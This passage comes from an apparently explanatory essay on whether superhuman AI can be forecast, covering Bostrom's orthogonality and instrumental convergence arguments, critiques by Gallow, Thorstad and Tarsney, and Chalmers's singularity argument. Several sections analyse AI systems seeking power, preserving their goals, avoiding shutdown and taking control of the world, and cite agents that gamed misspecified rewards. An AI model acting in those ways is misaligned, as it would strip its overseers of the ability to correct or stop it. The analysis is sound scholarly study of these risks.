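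This forecast requires a known goal, fixed rules and a known gap in skill. The goal matters most. Suppose the player with the 400-point lead is equally likely to be trying to win or to lose. A strong player who wants to lose can do so almost every time, so the player's expected score falls from 0.91 to about 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected between equal players. The forecaster still knows the gap in skill but can no longer use it to predict who will win. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, but nobody yet knows what goal a superhuman AI will pursue.

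The requirement of fixed rules is only partly met. Yampolskiy quotes a contrast that Arbital's contributors drew between chemistry and human psychology. We know chemistry well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. Human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. If an AI got its way by persuading people, they wouldn't know all the rules that governed the outcome.

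The gap in skill is also only partly known. Superhuman AI would be stronger than people by definition, but Elo ratings are calculated from past games, and people have never competed with a superhuman AI for control of anything important. The Elo formula also assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen may lose to a good club player. A superhuman AI might start with no money, no body and no legal rights, or in control of a large share of the world's computers.

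### Limits and competition

Some predictions don't require knowing an agent's goal because they are about what no agent can do. Nielsen's examples included sending signals faster than light and building devices that copy unknown quantum states. Pinball is a more familiar example. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculates that uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become as wide as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no predictor, however intelligent, can follow the ball any further.

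A superintelligence that could not predict the ball's thirteenth bounce could still tilt the table to send the ball where it wanted, so a limit on prediction is not always a limit on control. Such limits also rule out only some futures, and give no reason to expect any one of the others more than the rest.

Economic competition might narrow the range of outcomes. Suppose that many independent owners can copy a digital worker, that each copy costs £1 an hour to run, and that customers pay £5 for an hour of its work. Every owner gains by running another copy, and the extra supply pushes the price down towards £1. The owners' goals make little difference, because those who ignore costs will lose money and control less and less of the economy. Hanson reasoned similarly in 1998, when he expected economic growth to speed up sharply for a time once human biology no longer limited how fast the workforce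 could multiply.

The argument depends on competition among many agents, but Bostrom suspected that only one agent might matter. A single dominant AI could waste resources indefinitely without losing them to a more efficient rival, so a forecaster would have to know something about its aims to predict what it would do.

### Three ways to predict an AI's aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. If this "orthogonality thesis" is right, we can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goals from its intelligence alone. Bostrom nevertheless saw three ways to predict what a superintelligence would pursue: from its design, from what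 it inherited, and from the reasons that agents with different goals would share.

Prediction from design works if the designers can give an AI a stable goal of their choice. Anyone who knows who will build the AI and what they will want from it can then predict something about its behaviour before it exists. But an AI may learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) collects examples from simple systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

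Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into catastrophes, because language models understand instructions far better than these agents did. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act if it had the means, since a system can answer a moral question correctly without acting on that answer.

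Prediction from inheritance applies to an AI made by copying a human brain into software in great detail. The copy might keep the person's motives, and might keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent. Bostrom warned that errors in copying, or later improvements, could easily corrupt those motives. A language model learns from human writing, which connects it to humans much more loosely than copying a brain would, so the argument doesn't apply to it without further evidence.

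If forecasters did learn the goal, they might be able to predict much else. In a 1998 comment that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom reasoned that the creators of a superintelligence could influence its values, and that it could use its technology to reshape the world to suit those values. The world would therefore settle into the state that contained the most of whatever the superintelligence valued. If it valued pleasure, matter would end up in the arrangement that produced the most pleasure. Under this "track hypothesis," as Bostrom called it, the future contains a limited number of tracks, and once events are on one of them, they will inexorably reach its end. To find the likely tracks, forecasters would ask what values the most influential people will probably hold when the first superintelligence appears.

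Bostrom admitted that the end of a track might still be obscure. Working out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure could be very hard, and perhaps nobody could imagine what living in it would be like. The hypothesis also assumes that one value prevails. Several powerful AIs with different values might bargain and produce a mixture that none of them would have chosen alone. Some values also don't fix an end state. If a superintelligence were built to leave important decisions to people, a forecaster who knew this would still have to predict what people would decide.

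In 1998 Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have unintended values only if its creators made a serious mistake. By 2012 he thought it was probably technically easier to build one that cared only about calculating the digits of pi than one that cared about human welfare. That made it more important to know what could be predicted about an AI with an unknown or unintended goal.

For such cases, Bostrom relied on "instrumental convergence". An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it would help achieve a further goal. He argued that agents with almost any final goal would share some of these reasons. They would try to stay in existence, keep their final goals unchanged, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources. Even modest goals could have this effect. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources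 to check that it had counted correctly, as long as checking did not interfere with anything else it cared about.

Bostrom recognised exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to reassure trading partners, or do without more knowledge because it had good advisers. He noted that the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then fixes itself there for life and digests part of its own brain. He also thought competition between superintelligences could complicate matters in ways no one fully understood. Even where the reasons applied, he claimed only that an agent would pursue these five things, not that anyone could predict how.

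### Easy and hard predictions

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, begin their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by distinguishing "easy calls" from "hard calls". Hard calls include when something will happen, who will do it and in what order events will happen. In one of their easy calls, someone who buys a lottery ticket can safely expect not to win the jackpot, even though nobody can say which numbers will come up. Quirk picks out this example as a strength of the book in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central easy call is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default if they build it.

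The lottery prediction is easy because there are almost 14 million ways to draw six numbers from 49, and the machine is equally likely to draw any of them. A parallel argument about AI would need two similar premises. The first is that nearly all the goals an AI might have would bring it into conflict with people. The main reason to believe this is instrumental convergence, since an AI that only wanted more digits of pi could still use the matter and energy that people depend on. The second is that developers have little control over which goal the AI gets. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is true of present methods, although they don't think training is literally a lottery.

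A review in Lawfare objects that the prediction depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Nobody has to settle anything comparable before predicting that a lottery ticket will lose. The prediction about AI may be right, but it is easy only for someone who has already accepted the answers that Yudkowsky and Soares give. (Whether anything could show those answers to be wrong is a separate complaint.)

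### From useful to likely

Philosophers have also questioned the premise about conflict. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion pounds would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take up their lives and they would probably fail. To predict that an AI will seek resources, we have to know what drawbacks the attempt would have for it. Those drawbacks are whatever the AI doesn't want, so we can't identify them if we know nothing about its desires.

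Gallow then works out what follows if an AI's desires are random. The AI, called Sia, assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for those she likes better. Each number has the same average, is as likely to fall above that average as below it, and reveals nothing about the others. Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two available acts to the other, even if one is to seize a power station and the other is to dance the Macarena.

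The first of the three remaining biases is that, with more than two options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain. The value of an act that might lead to any of four worlds is an average of four random numbers, so it tends to be middling. An act with one certain result is more often the best option and more often the worst. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the typical spread in an act's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results, which is 1 for a certain result and ½ for four equally likely ones.

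Sia also tends to keep her desires and to leave herself more choices. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. She is comparing one possible future with the better of two others. If the values she assigns to all three futures come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three. Similarly, if she can take today's prize or wait for one of four different prizes on later days, she has a one in five chance of taking today's, because she will take it only if she likes it best.

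These biases are weaker than they look. Gallow imagines that Sia can choose certain survival, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Her bias towards acts that may lead to further choices makes her more likely to play, so it isn't a bias towards staying alive. A bias towards an act also doesn't mean she will probably choose it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that random desires give some reason for worry but do not make catastrophe the default outcome.

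Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power might help agents with many different goals to achieve them, the second is that many intelligent agents might therefore seek it, and the third is that they might seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, the evidence that power is useful does not rule out that an AI would care about other things that might stop it from seeking power.

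He also examines a theorem that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which seems to show that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room where it can stay in state A or state B. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Switching off gets the highest reward in only two of these, and in the other four a patient agent does better by entering the room. Adding more states to the room makes the share of assignments that favour switching off smaller.

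Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten arrangements out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents should now enter Dreamland. If they would, adding Dreamland is an easy solution to the problem. If they wouldn't, because the Dreamland states are much alike to them, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and this applies to the original theorem too. The result depends on how the modeller divides up the states, just as a sceptic's estimate of humanity's chances depended on how the sceptic divided up the possible futures.

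### How much survives when the goal is unknown

People expect resources to be useful because money or energy can serve many different ends, and counting states leaves this out. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to capture this while answering Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney defines power by the range of results an agent can bring about, and with what probabilities. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. From a weak position, an agent can give any one of them a 50% chance, leaving the other two with 25% each. From a strong position, it can give its chosen outcome an 80% chance, leaving the others with 10% each. An agent that cares which outcome it gets will prefer the strong position, whichever outcome it wants.

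The agent may also take risks to reach the strong position. Suppose it values its favourite outcome at 1 and everything else at 0, and that trying to reach that position has a probability p of ending in a disaster worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile if 0.8 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.5, so the agent will accept any risk below 37.5%. This answers Gallow's objection about the drawbacks of gaining power in cases like this one, where the gain is large and useful for every goal.

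Most real choices increase some abilities at the expense of others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of power can then predict which option an agent with an unknown goal will choose. For example, suppose an agent can choose between two positions that give it different influence over which of four outcomes occurs. In the first, it can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any single outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose the first position, where it can reduce that outcome's chance to zero instead of 1/6. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes should choose the second, where it can give that outcome a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing the agent's goal, nobody can say which position gives it more power in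 a sense that predicts its choice.

The difficulty disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that cares about outcomes can't be in a better position than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. How much instrumental convergence helps a forecaster therefore depends on the circumstances in which superhuman AI appears. If one system has a good chance of controlling almost everything, most goals would give it a strong reason to try, unless it already expected to do very well without trying. If it is one of many systems that keep one another in check, it would risk losing things it wanted by trying, and a forecaster could infer much less about its behaviour from convergence.

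Tarsney assumes an agent that judges its actions only by their results. A real AI might dislike seeking power whatever the results, much as Thorstad dislikes robbing banks. If we know nothing about the AI, it is as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it, so the overall prediction hardly changes. But developers will train and test real systems, so the systems' goals won't be random. Tarsney leaves open whether those goals will be safe, and is unsure how hard it will be to make them safe.

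Even a forecaster who is confident that an AI will seek power has to know how far its aims conflict with ours to predict how people will be affected. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't give way.

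In an Arbital thought experiment, people discover a huge alien machine. An engineer could infer from its superconducting cables that its builders wanted to move electrical energy efficiently, without knowing what they wanted the energy for. Someone can similarly expect a superhuman AI to want energy without knowing its goal. Whether it will buy electricity, build its own power stations or take ours depends on that goal and on what people can prevent.

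## The view that advanced AI is almost certain to arrive, in a form nobody can name

Predictions about what a superhuman AI would want matter only if somebody builds one. Some people are nearly certain that somebody will, although they can't say what kind of machine it will be or which line of research will produce it. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful argument for this position. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI+ is therefore roughly superhuman AI, and AI++ is superintelligence. The argument has three premises:

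1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

If all three are true, superintelligence will arrive unless a defeater prevents it. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Many advocates had expected the whole process to take only decades, and he thought the longer periods made the claim conservative but still interesting.

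A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It may be situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, or motivational, such as a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately did not count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Under his narrower definition, the argument can fail. Its first premise would be false if well-funded researchers tried for three centuries in peaceful conditions without success. But he admits that the boundary between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurred. If nobody could copy a brain because the computers would cost too much, one person could call this a shortage of resources, which would leave the argument intact, and another could call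 it a lack of capacity, which would refute the premise.

### Why each premise might be true

Chalmers's main support for the first premise is brain emulation, a simulation of a brain's internal processes detailed enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation would be AI. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that people could build the same processes into an artificial system, which need not be an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle objects that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would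 transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining objection is that something non-physical drives human behaviour and that nobody can copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

His other argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

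The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Learning algorithms, artificial evolution and ordinary programs all seem extendible. Brain emulation on its own does not, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. This is a problem for the argument, because brain emulation gives the clearest reason to expect human-level AI in the first place. Chalmers replies that emulated brains could run on faster hardware, work in large groups or teach researchers how intelligence works, which could help people find an extendible method. This reply is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument.

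The third premise restates Good's argument more exactly. It assumes that each generation of AI can design a successor more capable than itself by at least a fixed ratio. If that ratio is 1.1, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks opponents have their best chance in disputing this thesis, because further increases in intelligence may bring smaller gains in design ability.

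The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only some capacity that lets systems with more of it build systems with proportionately more again, and Chalmers suggests programming ability. If that capacity exploded, so would any other capacity that increased with it. Whether a capacity would increase with it has to be judged case by case, and Chalmers finds this more plausible for doing science than for being happy. Someone could therefore be sure that an explosion was coming without knowing which abilities it would include.

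Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, only three of whom had addressed his premises in detail. Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems beyond all ordinary computers, so AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that superintelligence needn't be such a machine. If human minds are ordinary computers, then so are the minds of mice, apes and Einstein, so intelligence can vary widely within that class. Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires a minimum improvement at every step, so the dispute is over whether AI systems would achieve it.

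Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Chalmers replied by pointing to his generous deadline. He thought people would more than likely be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the brain's remaining structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings, and called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He was much less confident about shorter periods. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

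Chalmers also repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher, and training teachers is part of teaching, so superteachers would train even better ones and cause a "teaching explosion". Anyone who rejects this but accepts Good's argument must explain how the two differ. Perhaps nobody can train the first superteacher, or perhaps the limits of the pupils' brains soon reduce the gains. An AI designer can build a bigger brain, which a teacher can't, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument doesn't guarantee an explosion.

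### Many routes and one obstacle

Other people are confident because there are several ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Vinge gave his four routes as a further reason to expect it. Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation) that several paths should eventually lead there, though nobody knows which will get there first.

Suppose there are five independent routes to advanced AI, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. A forecaster could reasonably bet against each route and still bet heavily that advanced AI will arrive. With ten routes, the chance would be about 97%.

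This calculation assumes that the routes are independent. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance of a shared obstacle that blocks all five, and each route still has a 30% chance overall. Each route then has a 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, chance of succeeding if the obstacle is absent. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁵), or about 72%. Ten routes would raise this only to about 79%, and no number of routes could raise it above 80%. Someone who is 95% sure of arrival must therefore be at least 95% sure that nothing blocks every route.

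Vinge's essay describes a possible obstacle of this kind, since three of his four routes rely largely on better hardware. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the human brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case Vinge thought the gap might be as large as ten orders of magnitude. He imagined that hardware progress would then level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The result would be a "golden age" with very powerful machines but no superhuman intelligence, though his fourth route, biological improvement of the brain, would remain.

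In 1998 Vinge described how software might prevent superhuman AI. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it obviously could never have happened. The analyst might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Hardware a million times as powerful would then bring only twice the gain of hardware a thousand times as powerful. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but he said he would bet on it if programming remained a deterministic kind of engineering. If people began to get results from powerful machines by non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought superhuman AI was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

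The more hopeful symptom appeared roughly on schedule. In 2012 a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells, beat older methods of recognising photographs by a wide margin. Today's leading AI systems are also neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of programming line by line. This success is good evidence against Murphy's Counterpoint, and it raises the probability of advanced AI more than a sixth or seventh speculative route would, because it makes an obstacle common to all the routes less likely.

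Forecasters who disagree sharply about the dangers of advanced AI can still agree that it is very likely to arrive. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports on a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). The project defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median probability that it would arrive by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group that recruits people with strong forecasting records, gave AGI by 2100 a lower probability, about 75%, with a range from 45% to 80%.

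None of these numbers is a probability of superintelligence, because an AI could meet the project's definition by being slightly better than people in most fields, a much smaller gap than the one between a person and a mouse. The project also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. So the sceptics expected powerful AI this century but thought humans would probably remain the main force for centuries afterwards. Displacement is only a rough guide to superintelligence, because people might keep control of machines far more capable than themselves. But Rosenberg and colleagues also list the time until AI far surpasses humans in all relevant domains among the main causes of disagreement.

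Chalmers's argument works only if all three of its premises are true, so each uncertain premise lowers the probability that it succeeds. Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 90%, and each later premise 90% if the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about 73%.

### What human evolution shows

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains why the evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, even though we know that evolution can produce human intelligence. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every species that can ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't infer the odds from our own case, just as a reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't discover the odds of winning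 by asking them whether they won.

How serious the problem is depends on what people can infer from their own existence, which is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

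Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms after heads but had only a 1% chance of it after tails, so the probability of heads rises from one half to 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for the outcome with more people. Before you learn your room number, you think tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning it makes the odds even.

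The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. It can multiply the odds of that view by as much as 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but others may dislike settling a biological question with so little biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved does not indicate whether intelligence evolves easily, so we need evidence that observers were not bound to find.

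Some other animals are intelligent, which our own existence did not guarantee. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows also evolved intelligence separately. One named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving abilities like these from very simple nervous systems therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't cover what happened before that common ancestor, including the origin of nervous systems, or the step from a crow's abilities to a person's.

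The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred, the people who succeed will have opened both in about the same time, since otherwise they would have failed. The hard locks and the time left at the end divide the hour into roughly equal parts, so more hard locks leave less time to spare.

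Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the period in which Earth can support life. If evolution had needed seven very improbable steps in a row, the chance of finishing that early, given that it finished at all, would be about 0.8⁷, or 21%. The more such steps it needed, the less likely this timing would be. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This evidence makes a long series of lucky accidents unlikely, but it can't show how improbable any single step was.

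Even if intelligence evolved easily, AI might still be hard to build. One option is to repeat evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The most powerful computer when they wrote reached 10¹⁶. At the recent rate of improvement, tenfold every 6.7 years, a century would add about 15 orders of magnitude, which would still fall just short of the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but it is unclear whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The other option is to rely on engineers to find a better method than evolution's, but the reasons to expect that they will must come from something other than evolution's success.

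Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers nevertheless gave that argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. That was a sensible change, because selection effects don't weaken the argument from emulation. The brain already exists, so copying it doesn't require whatever luck was needed for it to evolve.

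### Arguments that nobody can build it

If human-level AI were impossible, every AI route would fail together. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that it is impossible. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that can run on a computer.

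Complex systems such as the weather do resist exact modelling, but an AI doesn't have to follow the course of any particular brain. A weather simulation can't predict whether it will rain in London a year ahead, yet it can produce realistic storms. Chalmers's emulation likewise has to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour, and a system that learns from examples needs no model of the brain at all. Landgrebe and Smith object to learned systems too, because complex systems keep producing situations that past data don't represent. This is a real difficulty, but people also meet situations their experience hasn't prepared them for, and a human-level AI would only have to cope as well as they do.

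Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more precise claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, which makes human-level AI possible in principle, and offer a proof that machine learning cannot achieve it in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Dr Ingenia has to find a program of limited length that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance.

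Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this task is intractable, meaning that the computing time grows too fast with the complexity of the situations for any realistic computer to keep up. For instance, if the time doubled with every extra bit needed to describe a situation, a hundred extra bits would multiply it by about 10³⁰. The proof relies on another problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. In that problem, one is given examples labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether a short program can predict every label or no short program does appreciably better than guessing. Any method that let Dr Ingenia always succeed would also solve this problem.

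In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds a gap in the proof's last step. The examples in the intractable problem can follow any pattern, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on patterns that no human would produce. The proof therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which was already known. Guerzhoy adds that the same mathematics would apply if the proof were about recognising images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, instead of human-level AI. It would then prove that computers can't learn to recognise those photographs, when in fact they can.

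This objection defeats the proof as it stands, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machine learning will succeed. A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour in exact mathematical terms and allow for methods that happen to suit that behaviour. Even then, it would not rule out approaches other than machine learning. The proof is also about behaving like people, which a superhuman AI need not do, just as chess programs beat every human player without playing like a human.

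### Could people decide not to build it?

Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. As superhuman AI came closer, most people might turn against it, and governments might try to prevent it by legal, financial or military means. Vinge thought such attempts would fail. He argued that automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". When Chalmers discussed the question at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff generally agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

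These arguments depend on incentives, which differ between technologies. A cloned baby would give no country an advantage over its rivals, and nobody is known to have cloned a person, although biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, and their history supports Vinge's argument. Many governments agreed in 1972 to give them up, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a large programme for years afterwards.

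A ban would also have to last. If a worldwide ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving for a century and a 5% chance of surviving for three. Such a ban could easily make a forecast of advanced AI by 2050 wrong, but it would be much less likely to prevent advanced AI from arriving within the next few centuries. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a superhuman system that would prevent people from building others until they understood the risks better. Chalmers doubted that this would work, because a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same ability, and somebody might build a more capable system first.

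The machines could also stop the process themselves, either because their designers had made them unwilling to create successors or because they decided that successors were against their interests. Superhuman AI would then arrive, but superintelligence might not.

Chalmers's conclusion still holds, because it applies only absent defeaters. Anyone who drops that condition has to lower the probability. For example, someone who is 95% sure that advanced AI will arrive absent defeaters, and who sees a 20% chance of a permanent defeater, should be only 76% sure that it will arrive.

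Calling the outcome inevitable may make a halt less likely, since people rarely work for something they think is hopeless. Vinge gave a related warning in 1998, after Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was good and very nearly inevitable. Vinge was drawn to this conclusion and thought his bias should make him careful. He noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true. Together, the claims give people a reason to join in and a reason not to resist, but they are not evidence that anyone can build the machine. He added that both claims are sometimes true, and that people should compare events with the scenarios they had imagined.

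### What twenty empty years would show

That comparison is difficult if the prediction has no date. Suppose someone is 95% sure that superhuman AI will arrive eventually, with 47.5% on the next 20 years and 47.5% on all later years, leaving 5% on never. If 20 years pass without superhuman AI, only the last two possibilities remain, and the probability of eventual arrival becomes 47.5/(47.5 + 5), or about 90%, a drop of only about five percentage points.

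The calculation is correct. The person thought superhuman AI might well take longer than 20 years, so the delay was not very surprising. Confidence would fall further if the person had also committed to a schedule for later years. If each further 20-year period received half of the remaining probability of arrival, confidence would drop to 70% after 60 years without superhuman AI and 37% after a century. But delay barely lowers the confidence of a person who expects a long wait. Someone who gave 10% to arrival in the next century, 85% to later centuries and 5% to never would still be 94% sure of eventual arrival after a century without it.

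Leaving the route open protects the prediction from refutation in a similar way. If there are five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If one route fails completely, that chance falls to 76%, but it returns to 83% if somebody thinks of an equally promising new one. Adding a route can be reasonable, but a believer who can always add another never has to concede that the prediction was wrong.

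Dates make the prediction easier to test. Suppose a second forecaster gives a 90% chance that superhuman AI will arrive within the same 20 years, and it doesn't. The second forecaster had given that outcome a 10% chance and the first person 52.5%, so an observer who had trusted the two equally would now favour the first by about five to one. The same evidence would favour someone who had been certain that superhuman AI would never arrive over the first person by less than two to one, because the first person had also thought 20 years without it more likely than not.

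Nobody now alive is likely to see Chalmers's deadline of "within centuries" pass. The sceptics in the 2023 project made a more testable prediction when they gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, since a failure by then would count heavily against them. Chalmers's second premise may be testable sooner, because its deadline is measured from the arrival of human-level AI. If Jensen Huang was right in 2026 that AGI had arrived, and if his AGI meets Chalmers's definition of AI, then AI+ should follow within decades. If it did not, and no war, shortage or ban explained the delay, the second premise would be in doubt.

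## The view that the step to superhuman AI can be forecast from measured trends

Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI because he was arguing only that it would come. Forecasters who want a date measure how fast AI is improving, make an assumption about how that pace will change, and calculate when AI will reach some threshold.

One widely used measurement is METR's "time horizon", the length of task at which an AI model succeeds about half the time. METR measures length by how long the tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people. It first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

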